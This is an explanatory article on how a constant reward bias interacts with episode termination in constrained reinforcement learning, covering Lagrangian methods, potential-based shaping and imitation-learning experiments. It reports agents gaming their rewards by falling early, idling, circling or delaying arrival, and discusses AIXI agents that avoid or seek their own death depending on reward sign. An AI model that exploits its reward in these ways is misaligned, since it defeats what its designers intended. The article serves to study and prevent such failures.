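# Adding a constant to keep rewards positive in constrained reinforcement learning, and how it changes when agents end episodes

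## Episodes, rewards, costs and constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that the agent receives after every action, calculated by a rule that the designer writes. Many designers add the same constant, called the reward bias, to the reward at every step. If all episodes (the separate attempts from which the agent learns) last equally long, the bias doesn't affect which behaviour is best, because it changes every total by the same amount. But if the agent can make an episode longer or shorter, a positive bias encourages it to continue the episode and a negative one encourages it to end the episode. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep some measure of unwanted behaviour under a limit. This further complicates the effect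 of the bias, because the most common methods subtract a penalty from the reward and change the size of that penalty during training.

### The agent and its return

A legged robot has to cross a room without falling. Many times a second, its controller reads the *state*, which consists of the joint angles, the tilt and speed of the body, and the distance left to the far wall. It then chooses an *action*, such as a set of target positions for the joints. The *policy*, written π, is the rule that maps states to actions. In current work it is usually a neural network that outputs probabilities over actions. The room and the laws of physics (or, for most of the training, a simulator) determine the next state. The reward function returns a number that might be higher for progress towards the wall and lower for wasted effort. If the next state depends only on the present state and action, the task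 is a Markov decision process.

The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps from now counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task has no natural end.

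Both the policy and the room involve chance, so algorithms work with expected returns. The *value function* V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. The *advantage* of the action is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose the robot stands in the middle of the room with an expected return of 20. A long stride that raises the expected return to 22 has an advantage of 2, while a lunge that will probably topple the robot and lowers the expected return to 5 has an advantage of −15. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, does this while keeping each change to the policy small.

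A second network, the critic, usually estimates V. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm moves the critic's estimate for s towards r + γV(s′). Updating one of the critic's estimates from another is called *bootstrapping*, and it needs a special rule for the last step of an episode.

### How an episode ends

An episode ends when the robot falls, reaches the wall, or is still upright at the simulator's time limit. A fall or an arrival is a *termination*, after which the agent earns no further reward. Stopping at the time limit is a *truncation*. The robot could have kept walking, and the designer stopped the run only to start a new one from somewhere else.

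In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues describe termination as entry into an *absorbing state*, an imaginary state that leads only to itself and always yields zero reward. A terminated state therefore has a value of zero, and the critic's target at the last step is just the reward r. For tasks with no time limit of their own, they proposed in 2017 that the critic keep bootstrapping at a truncation, as though the run had continued. When the limit is part of the task, they treat it as a true termination and show the agent how much time remains. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an agent that could see the remaining time learned to throw itself forward and fall in the last moments, gaining some extra distance when falling could no longer lose it future reward.

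Newer systems also treat *truncation* and *termination* separately. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), where a robot learns to climb and vault over obstacles, the critic bootstraps from the final state when an episode reaches its time limit, whereas a contact of more than 1 newton on the torso resets the episode. Designers cut episodes short like this largely to save computation, since a robot on its back gathers little useful experience of walking. *HuMBLE* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a method for training humanoid robots to walk like people, ends an episode when the ground forces grow too large, the robot collides with itself, or its torso strays far from the intended height and orientation.

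The value after termination is zero by convention, but it still affects what the agent learns. A standing robot has a *continuation value*, the expected total discounted reward if the episode goes on, and a fall replaces that value with zero. A fall is therefore a loss when the continuation value is positive and a gain when it is negative, in which case training will make falls more likely. The sign of the reward matters here, whereas in a task of fixed length only the differences between rewards would matter.

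### Costs and limits

A designer who wants the robot to stay clear of the furniture could subtract a fixed penalty for every bump, but would then have to guess how large to make it. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) showed in *Constrained Policy Optimization* that a robot's behavior can be sensitive to this choice. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle, part of which lay outside a safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot pursued the reward and committed many violations, while with a weight of 5 it avoided violations but never learned to earn any reward.

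The alternative is to record unwanted behaviour in a signal of its own, the *cost*, and to put a limit on the total. A problem of this form is a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), and the standard reference for its theory is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy, J_C(π) for its expected discounted total cost, and d for the limit. The task is then to

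maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

When there are several kinds of cost, each has its own limit. Some papers, including *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021), add up rewards and costs over a fixed number of steps without discounting.

The designer chooses what the cost measures. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained seven legged robots under eleven constraints at once, with two kinds of cost. One kind is 1 when an event occurs and 0 otherwise. For example, the body-contact cost is 1 when any part of the robot other than its feet touches something, so its average is the probability of such a contact. The other kind measures a quantity, such as how fast a foot slides while it is on the ground. The cap on body contact was 0.025 per step. Kim and colleagues divide a per-step cap by 1 − γ to get a limit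 on the discounted sum, which at γ = 0.99 would give d = 2.5.

The limit in a CMDP applies to an average over episodes, so a policy can satisfy it even if some episodes exceed it. Cost, like reward, stops accumulating when an episode ends. If falling ends the episode, a robot that falls over in the doorway never reaches the furniture, so it stays within a limit on bumps and incurs no cost unless the designer has attached one to the fall itself.

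### Methods that enforce the limit

To keep the agent within the limit, a Lagrangian method has it maximise a *penalised reward* at each step, r − λc, where the *Lagrange multiplier* λ sets how much a unit of cost c weighs against a unit of reward r. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and changing λ in proportion to the difference between the measured total cost, J_C, and the limit, d. λ rises if the robot bumps into too much and falls, though never below zero, if the total cost is under the limit. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, write the basic rule as λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d)), where α is a learning rate. The designer no longer has to guess a weight, but, as Achiam and colleagues point out, the method guarantees the limit only for the policy at convergence, and λ may overshoot before then.

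Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), introduced by Achiam and colleagues, computes a new multiplier at each update instead of carrying one over from the last. It looks for the policy with the highest expected advantage among those that keep the predicted total cost within d and stay close to the current policy. The policies close enough to qualify form the trust region, where advantages measured under the current policy remain a fair guide to the new one. An exact search is impractical for a network with thousands of parameters, so CPO uses linear approximations of the objective and the cost and a quadratic approximation of the distance between policies. It solves this simpler problem, then shortens the step until the estimates respect the limit. If the simpler problem has no solution that meets the limit, CPO takes a step aimed only at lowering the cost. The proven bound on how far an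 update can exceed the limit contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99, so the guarantee is loose. In Achiam and colleagues' experiments, CPO nevertheless held the cost close to the limit, while a Lagrangian-type method often corrected too much or too little. Sun and colleagues cite later, less favourable results from Safety Gym, a set of benchmark tasks, where approximation errors kept CPO from fully satisfying the constraint while a simple Lagrangian method satisfied it.

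Lagrangian methods have since become the default. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes them as dominant among methods that learn without a model of the environment. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds the multiplier to PPO, is a standard baseline in *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for running power systems, and in *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026), a paper on automated vehicles. Much of the research on Lagrangian methods aims to steady the multiplier. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses a feedback rule from control engineering. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) tries a different controller, and Ding and colleagues add a quadratic penalty for exceeding the limit.

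Researchers still use other families of methods. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on CPO and its trust region. Kim and colleagues used a barrier method, in which a logarithmic term drops steeply as the cost nears its limit. The term "barrier" is also used more broadly. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) distinguishes between barriers that reshape the reward or cost, those that filter actions while the system runs, and those that act as constraints during policy optimisation. Shielding methods such as *ProSh* (2025) restrict the actions open to the agent. Sauté PPO, another baseline in *PowerZooJax*, shows the agent how much of its cost budget is left, and Sun and colleagues end the episode when the agent breaks the constraint. One chapter of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers Lagrangian methods,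 CPO, shields and barrier functions.

The reward bias depends on where a method puts the cost. Lagrangian and penalty methods subtract the cost, weighted by λ, from the reward that the agent maximises, so a growing λ can turn a positive reward negative. Methods that filter actions leave the designer's reward unchanged.

### Why designers add a constant

Rewards for walking robots often consist largely of penalties. The reward in Kim and colleagues' work consists of three penalties, on the squared error in following the commanded velocity, the squared joint torque, and jerky commands. The highest possible reward for a step is zero, and a robot that exerts any torque receives a negative reward.

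Suppose the robot in the room had a reward of this kind, and its designer ended the episode at a fall without adding a penalty for falling. If every step gives a reward of −0.5 and the crossing takes 200 steps, a perfect crossing totals −100 before discounting. Falling after ten steps totals only −20, even if each step gives −2. Falling immediately is therefore better than crossing, and an agent that learns to do it is correctly maximizing the reward it was given. This is a *termination incentive*, meaning that the agent raises its return by ending the episode sooner.

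A bonus for finishing the task does not always remove the incentive to end the episode early, because the continuation value depends on how well the agent currently acts. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a goal behind two pillars. Each step carried a penalty of 0.05 plus the distance to the goal in metres, and reaching the goal earned a reward of 5. In preliminary runs, where a collision ended the episode, the policy trained without Hao's extra penalty for coming near a pillar collapsed to a collision rate of 100%. Hao treated this as a failure to learn and afterwards let the arm pass through the pillars with a penalty of 0.2 per step. Under the final reward's coefficients, a skilled policy would get a higher return from reaching the goal than from crashing, but an unskilled one that wanders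 for up to a hundred steps would not. An incentive to terminate early in training could therefore explain the collapse, though Hao did not test this.

The usual remedy is a *survival bonus*, a constant positive reward that the robot collects at every step while it stays up. Zhang and colleagues include one in the reward for their humanoids to discourage premature termination and keep the total reward positive. *Robot Crash Course* (2025), which trains robots to fall softly, adds a constant for a different reason. It gives the agent positive rewards from the start of training, which makes learning easier.

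A survival bonus can also encourage an agent to stay alive instead of doing its task. When Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper without discounting and without letting the agent observe the time, it learned to stay in place and collect its bonus for being alive. They suspected that conflicting value estimates had disrupted training in that setting, so the bonus was probably not the only cause, but it did reward standing still. An agent that gains by prolonging the episode has a *survival incentive*. Whether a given constant creates one depends on its size relative to the other rewards and on how much longer one policy keeps the episode going than another.

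## How a constant added to every step changes which policy is best

To predict whether a constant will change the agent's behaviour, a designer needs to know each policy's return without the constant and how long its episodes last. Simple algebra then gives the size of the constant at which one policy becomes better than another.

### The discounted length of an episode

*Derivation.* Suppose an episode lasts T steps and the designer adds b to each of its T rewards. The return changes by

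b + γb + γ²b + … + γ^(T−1)·b = b(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ).

Without discounting (γ = 1), the change is simply bT. The fraction (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) is the episode's *discounted length*, a count of its steps in which later steps weigh less. Episodes under the same policy can differ in length by chance, so write L(π) for the expected discounted length under π. The expected return with the bias is then

J(π) + b·L(π).

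The bias adds an amount to each policy's return that depends only on how long its episodes last. Discounting limits this amount. At γ = 0.99, an episode of 10 steps has a discounted length of 9.6, one of 200 steps has 86.6, and no episode can exceed 100. The bias therefore adds much more for a robot that crosses the room than for one that falls almost at once, but it adds almost the same amount for a walk of 1,000 steps as for one of 2,000.

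*Derivation.* Two policies π₁ and π₂ earn the same when J(π₁) + b·L(π₁) = J(π₂) + b·L(π₂), which happens at

b = (J(π₁) − J(π₂)) / (L(π₂) − L(π₁)).

The better policy changes as b crosses this value. If the two policies have the same expected discounted length, the gap between them stays at J(π₁) − J(π₂) for every b, so their order never changes. The ranking of all policies therefore stays the same for every b only if they all have the same expected discounted length. This is true of tasks that never end, where every policy has a discounted length of 1/(1 − γ), and of tasks that always run for a fixed number of steps.

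When γ is below 1, adding a constant to every step can change which of two policies is better even if their episodes have the same average length. For example, one policy's episodes might always last 10 steps, while another's last either 1 step or 19, with equal probability. Both average 10 steps, but at γ = 0.9 their expected discounted lengths are 6.5 and 4.8, so each unit of positive bias raises the first policy's expected discounted return by 1.7 more than the second's.

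A time limit doesn't shorten an episode for the purposes of the formula if the critic bootstraps at the truncation.

The robot loses 100 in a 200-step crossing but only 20 if it falls after 10 steps. Without discounting, the two policies have equal returns at b = (−100 + 20)/(10 − 200), or about 0.42, and the crossing is better above that. With a bias of 0.45, the crossing totals −10 and the fall −15.5, so the longer episode is better even though each of its steps still has a reward of −0.05. The bias needed depends on the quickest and least penalized way to end the episode. If the robot could fall in a single step and lose only 2, the crossing would be better only when b exceeded 0.49. If the fall's return were zero, b would have to exceed 0.5, the value at which the crossing's return reaches zero.

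### A corridor with three policies

The added constant can also be too large. Suppose an agent stands in a corridor where every step gives a reward of −1, without discounting. The goal is 5 steps away and gives an extra 10 on arrival. A pit beside the agent ends the episode after 1 step. If the agent does neither, it idles until the task ends at step 20, after which no reward counts. The return is 5 for walking to the goal, −1 for entering the pit, and −20 for idling.

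With a bias of b added to every step, the return is 5 + 5b for reaching the goal, −1 + b for entering the pit and −20 + 20b for idling. The goal beats the pit when 4b > −6, which means b > −1.5. It beats idling when 15b < 25, which means b < 5/3.

| Bias b | Pay for an ordinary step | Goal | Pit | Idling | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −3 | −5 | −3 | −60 | Pit |
| −1.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −50 | Goal and pit tie |
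| 0 | −1 | 5 | −1 | −20 | Goal |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Goal |
| 5/3 | 0.67 | 13.3 | 0.67 | 13.3 | Goal and idling tie |
| 2 | 1 | 15 | 1 | 20 | Idling |

A bias of 1 already makes every reward non-negative, but a designer who chooses 2 to be safe gets an agent that idles. The advice to "keep the rewards positive" sets a minimum for the bias but no maximum. No bias was needed in this corridor, because going to the goal was already the best of the three policies at b = 0.

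The upper limit on b depends on how long the agent can idle. If the task ended after N steps, the limit would be (N + 5)/(N − 5), which is 5/3 for 20 steps, about 1.11 for 100, and closer to 1 for longer tasks. A bias of 1.5 is safe in the corridor as described, but idling becomes the best policy if the designer lets episodes run for more than 25 steps, even with the same rewards.

Discounting has the opposite effect. At γ = 0.9, the 20 steps of idling shrink to a discounted length of 8.8, and the 5 steps to the goal only to 4.1. The goal then stays best for b between about −1.12 and 2.40. The lower limit rises because discounting also reduces the value of the reward at the goal, which makes the goal's advantage over the pit smaller.

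With only three policies to choose from, the agent cannot delay its arrival. If it could also idle for 15 steps and then walk to the goal, it would arrive at step 20 with a return of −10 + 20b, which exceeds the return of the direct walk when b is greater than 1. At b = 1 an ordinary step has zero reward, so an undiscounted agent gains nothing by arriving sooner. A bias can therefore make the agent arrive as late as possible without changing its destination. In a Lagrangian method, costs shift all of these thresholds again, because the weighted cost lowers the reward for some steps and not for others.

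### The bias as a hidden termination penalty

*Derivation.* The length formula splits into two parts:

b(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) = b/(1 − γ) − γ^T·b/(1 − γ).

Every policy receives the first part, b/(1 − γ), whatever it does. The rest is a single deduction of b/(1 − γ), discounted as if it fell one step after the last reward. When γ is below 1, a positive bias therefore ranks policies exactly as a termination penalty of b/(1 − γ) would. For b = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the penalty is 50. (A designer who charges it on the last step itself should use 49.5, because that step carries one factor of γ less.)

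At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.5 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 50, and an agent that ends the episode loses all of it. A bonus that is small next to the other rewards can therefore act as a large penalty on ending the episode. The size of this penalty depends on the discount factor as much as on the bonus, so the same 0.5 amounts to a penalty of 5 at γ = 0.9 and 500 at γ = 0.999. The penalty also applies to every termination, so an agent loses as much by reaching its goal as by falling over. A designer who writes a termination penalty directly can apply it only to falls.

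A payment at the end can cancel the effect.

*Derivation.* Pay b on each of the first T − 1 steps, and b/(1 − γ) on the terminating step in place of b. The discounted total is

b(1 − γ^(T−1))/(1 − γ) + γ^(T−1)·b/(1 − γ) = b/(1 − γ),

which doesn't depend on T. In the example, the last step would pay 50 where it used to pay 0.5. An agent that ends its episode then loses nothing by it, since it collects at once what the bias would have paid it forever.

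*Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) derives the same correction with the opposite sign, because it subtracts a constant from the rewards. The correction is meant to make reward centering, which speeds up learning by subtracting the average reward, safe in tasks that end. It is applied at the end of the episode and represents all the shifts the agent would have received in the absorbing state.

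The correction fails at γ = 1, where b/(1 − γ) is infinite. De Asis and colleagues give a second version of their method that shifts the reward by (1 − γ)b on an ordinary step and by b on the terminating step. At γ = 1, ordinary steps are not shifted and every episode receives the same shift at the end, so the best policy doesn't change. If a designer wants to keep a constant on every step without discounting, and no episode can exceed N steps, adding b(N − T) at the end of an episode of length T brings the total added to every episode to bN. In the corridor, where N = 20, an agent that reached the goal in 5 steps would receive another 15b on arrival.

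### Why textbooks call the constant harmless

If a task never ends, adding a constant c to every reward raises the value of every state by c/(1 − γ) and leaves the best policy unchanged. If the task can end, the constant can change which policy is best. With a positive constant, an agent might prefer to stay in a maze, or to drag out a game of noughts and crosses that it is going to win.

The same textbooks also write episodic tasks as endless ones by adding an absorbing state, which makes it easy to miss a condition of the proof. The blog post *Optimal value function of shifted rewards* explains that the constant must be added to every reward, including those in the absorbing state. A program that stops the episode at termination never gives rewards there, so those rewards stay at zero while all the others shift. The agent then maximises a different objective, although the designer believes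 that all rewards have moved by the same amount.

In the post's example, an agent on a grid earns 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes these to 0 and −1. In the endless version, the agent would keep receiving −1 at every step after reaching the goal. If the episode ends at the goal, the agent avoids those losses, which encourages it to get there quickly.

In that grid the mistake happens to do no harm as long as γ is below 1.

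If the agent reaches the goal after k steps, its return is γ^k under the original reward and −(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ) under the new one. The second return is an increasing linear function of the first, so both rewards rank policies in the same order, even when k is random. A constant can therefore change the best policy when episode lengths differ, but it doesn't always do so.

If the grid has a pit one step away that gives no extra reward, the subtraction changes the ranking. Under the original reward, the pit is worth 0 and any goal the agent can reach is worth more. After the subtraction, the pit is worth −1 and every goal more than one step away is worth less than the pit.

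### Potential-based shaping

Paying out b/(1 − γ) at the end is a special case of an older result about *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide an agent while it learns. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell asked which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on their paper, illustrates the problem with a bicycle that loses 1 for every move and gains 100 for reaching a goal. Suppose a designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. Moving forward now earns 2 and moving back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 every time it goes round, and circling forever earns more than reaching the goal. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported the same behaviour in a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for driving towards the goal and not punished for driving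 away. It went round in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell's remedy was to give each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and to add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for a move from s to s′. If each state on the bicycle's route has a potential 3 higher than the one before, then without discounting a move forward gains an extra 3 and a move back loses 3. Circling earns no net bonus.

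Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what this does to an episode that ends. Over N steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. What remains is

shaped return = original return + γ^N·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀),

where s₀ is the first state and s_N the last. No action can affect Φ(s₀). But the agent's actions influence where and when the episode ends, so the term with Φ(s_N) can change the best policy. Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero at the state where an episode ends.

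He demonstrates the problem with an agent that can step to either of two terminal states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. If the starting state has a potential of zero, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the state with the lower original reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

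For shaping to leave the best policy unchanged, only the potential of an episode's last state needs to be zero, and that state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it without stopping. According to the slides for Grześ's talk, Ng, Harada and Russell had earlier required zero shaping reward for actions taken in the goal state, but an episodic agent takes no actions there. Grześ's 2010 doctoral thesis set the shaping reward to zero on the final move, which also fails because the differences in potential can reappear one step earlier.

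The reward bias fits into this scheme exactly.

*Derivation.* Give every state the same potential, Φ = −b/(1 − γ). The shaping reward on an ordinary step is then

F = −γb/(1 − γ) + b/(1 − γ) = b,

which is the bias. If the terminal state has zero potential, as Grześ requires, the last step pays 0 + b/(1 − γ). This is the payment that cancels the bias. If the designer pays only b on the last step, as most programs do, the terminal state has kept its potential of −b/(1 − γ). Grześ's leftover term is then −γ^N·b/(1 − γ), which is the hidden termination penalty.

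Grześ's example needs two terminal states with different potentials, but the bias gives every terminal state the same potential and changes the ranking of policies only through when episodes end. It can therefore affect even a task with only one way to end.

Later work has kept the condition. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes zero potential at every terminal state as the standard convention for episodic tasks. It adds that shaping lowers the value of all actions in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so an agent that picks the highest-valued action behaves as before. *PlatoLTL* (2026), a method for training agents on instructions written in a formal logic, overrides the potential at the end of an episode for the same reason.

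Shaping theory also explains why a plain bias isn't safe in general. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that if the designer knows nothing about the task, only extra rewards of the potential form are certain to preserve the best policies. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens their results on when this holds. A bias without the extra reward at the end of the episode lacks this form, so it changes the best policy in some tasks, such as the corridor. In a particular task, other changes to the reward may also be harmless, as in the grid without a pit. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies of a given task.

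Designers still add bonuses outside these limits, sometimes using a language model to write them. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies rewards generated this way and notes that they are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. It describes bonuses paid at every step as more of a problem than a single bonus for a milestone, because repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending. A milestone bonus can still change which route the agent prefers, but the agent cannot collect it again by waiting.

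### Death in universal agents

In theory, the sign of the reward also matters for agents far more capable than a walking robot. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied AIXI in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. AIXI is a mathematical model of a general intelligence that can learn any computable environment, though no real computer could run it. It considers all the programs that might be generating its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

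At each step AIXI receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward. The probabilities it assigns to the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. Such a distribution is a *semimeasure*, and AIXI needs semimeasures because some programs stop producing output and no general procedure can identify all of them in advance. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, the agent has a 3% chance of receiving no more percepts. It would then take no further actions, since it needs a new percept to choose the next one.

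They prove that this kind of death is equivalent to entering an absorbing state with zero reward. Percepts that never arrive add the same amount to the expected total as percepts with zero reward, which is nothing. An agent can therefore treat death as worth exactly zero even though nobody assigned it that value.

Two theorems follow for an agent that knows its environment and has at least one action whose value isn't zero. The agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death if rewards are never negative, and takes such an action whenever one is available if all rewards are negative. The proofs rely on death having a value of zero, which is worse than any future with positive value and better than any with negative value.

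Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent expects an average of 0.6 if it lives, while dying is worth 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the rewards lie between −1 and 0, and living is worth −0.4 while dying is still worth 0. Death has gone from the worst possible outcome to the best. To preserve the agent's original preference, the designer would have to give death a reward of −1 as well. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number would not reverse the preference, because it doesn't change their signs.

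Martin and colleagues call this result surprising because, in the standard setting, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change an agent's preferences. The exception arises here for the same reason as the mistake in the grid, because one value stays at zero while the others shift. The theorem for non-negative rewards shows only that an agent won't choose certain death. An agent with positive rewards may still accept some risk of dying in return for a higher reward.

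AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, but it can never observe its own death, the one event that would show the environment is unsafe. Each risky step it survives therefore makes it more confident that the environment is safe. In the long run, its estimate of the chance of dying on the path it actually takes falls to zero, whatever the true risk. It may still believe that an action it never takes, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer restarts the agent after each termination, so the agent can learn from episodes that ended badly.

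Martin and colleagues suggest that the reward range could serve as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have an incentive to destroy itself once it became competent enough, perhaps before it became dangerous, and nobody would need to define "dangerous" in advance. They present the idea as tentative and acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a hazard. A reasonably safe way for the agent to destroy itself would also be hard to design.

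Hutter has since reconsidered what the missing probability means, and in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue that it can just as naturally be read as total ignorance about what comes next. They calculate expected utilities with Choquet integrals, a way of averaging when probabilities are imprecise, and recover the standard value function as a special case. The reversal therefore still applies to an agent that uses the standard value function. But it depends on assigning a value of zero to any history that breaks off, and Wyeth and Hutter leave that value for the designer to choose.

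## Experiments on reward sign and when agents end an episode

Some of the clearest evidence on reward sign comes from imitation learning, where the designer does not write the reward. The agent learns from recordings of an expert, and a formula calculates its reward from how closely it resembles the expert. Several formulas reward resemblance equally well in theory but differ in sign, so researchers can compare them to isolate the effect of sign.

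### A classifier that sets the reward

In 2016, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains two networks against each other. One is the agent's policy. The other, the *discriminator*, takes a state and an action and outputs D, the estimated probability that they came from the expert and not from the agent. The agent's reward rises with D. Three formulas are common:

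| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Always positive |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | Always negative |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | Either |

Ordinary implementations give no reward after termination, which is equivalent to entering an absorbing state worth zero. The positive formula therefore encourages the agent to prolong the episode and the negative one encourages it to end the episode, however well it imitates the expert. The third formula is the sum of the other two, and its effect depends on how closely the agent currently resembles the expert.

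Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, isolated the effect of the reward's sign by removing imitation. They used a fixed, untrained discriminator that output D = 0.5 for every state and action, so the reward, −log(1 − D), was a constant 0.69 per step. This reward was a survival bonus that contained no information about the expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the agent still reached an episode reward of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's. It also outperformed behavioural cloning, which trains a network directly to copy the expert's action in each state. A fair score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that an imitation method has learned anything from the demonstrations.

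The same bonus is harmful when the task is to finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal, but the agent could step back once from the second state to the first before finishing.

*Derivation.* Suppose the agent always steps back once, and the discriminator has fully adapted to it. The opening move makes up half of the moves of both expert and agent, so D = 1/2. The final move makes up half of the expert's moves but a quarter of the agent's, so D = 2/3. The expert never steps back, so there D = 0. Under −log(1 − D), these moves earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route returns

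0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78,

and the detour returns

0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44.

The agent earns more by stepping back because, although that step earns nothing, it lets the agent collect the reward for the opening move again. The direct route would earn more only if γ were below about 0.73, far lower than most designers use.

### Learning a reward for the absorbing state

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), gives the absorbing state a reward instead of treating it as worth zero. DAC adds the absorbing state to the end of every terminated expert and agent episode, and marks it with an extra network input that is 1 in this state and 0 in all others. The discriminator can then estimate whether having finished resembles the expert's behaviour, and DAC computes the absorbing state's reward, rₐ, with the same formula as for any other state. Because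 the agent stays in the absorbing state forever, this adds γrₐ/(1 − γ) to the reward for the last step.

This has the same form as the terminal reward that cancels a reward bias, except that DAC learns its size from the demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues also tried adding the whole sum directly at termination, but this was much less stable than having the critic learn the value step by step.

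One set of experiments tested DAC on a simulated Kuka robot arm with three blocks on a table. In one task the arm had to reach a given block in as few frames as possible, and in the other it had to push one block next to another. People wearing virtual-reality headsets provided 600 demonstrations. With the reward −log(1 − D) and no special treatment of the absorbing state, the agent failed completely, while DAC learned quickly. The pseudocode for DAC uses the reward formula that can be positive or negative, so this comparison may have changed both the formula and the treatment of the absorbing state.

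A larger comparison, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), tested several reward formulas with and without the absorbing state. In tasks with variable-length episodes, −log(1 − D) performed much better than the others without the absorbing state, but the advantage disappeared when the state was added. Much of the formula's success apparently came from the survival incentive. With the absorbing state, the formula that can give both positive and negative rewards did best on demonstrations generated by trained agents, and log D was only marginally worse.

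Newer methods still have this problem. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) reports a related one in contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains a critic to estimate how likely the agent is to reach a given goal. The established version doesn't account for the future lost when a failure ends the episode, so it overestimates the value of risky actions. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) deals with robot manipulation, where success ends the episode and an agent with positive learned rewards may never finish. It subtracts the highest possible reward from every reward, which makes them all negative. This suits tasks that can end only in success. If dropping the object also ended the episode, the same shift would encourage the agent to drop it.

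### Rewards that take both signs

DAC also has a weakness, because it uses the same absorbing state for every kind of ending. If the expert always finishes, the absorbing state resembles expert behaviour, and an agent can collect that state's reward by ending the episode in the wrong way. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested this on five small grid tasks. In two of them, Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. In the other three, the episode can also end in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue one ends the episode either way. In DistShift, stepping into lava ends the episode.

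Their alternative was log D − log(1 − D), which they call a neutral reward, with no learned reward for the absorbing state. All agents learned from 1,000 expert episodes of about ten steps each. The success rates below come from three training runs per method, with 20 test episodes for each run:

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
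| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant log 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| DAC | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

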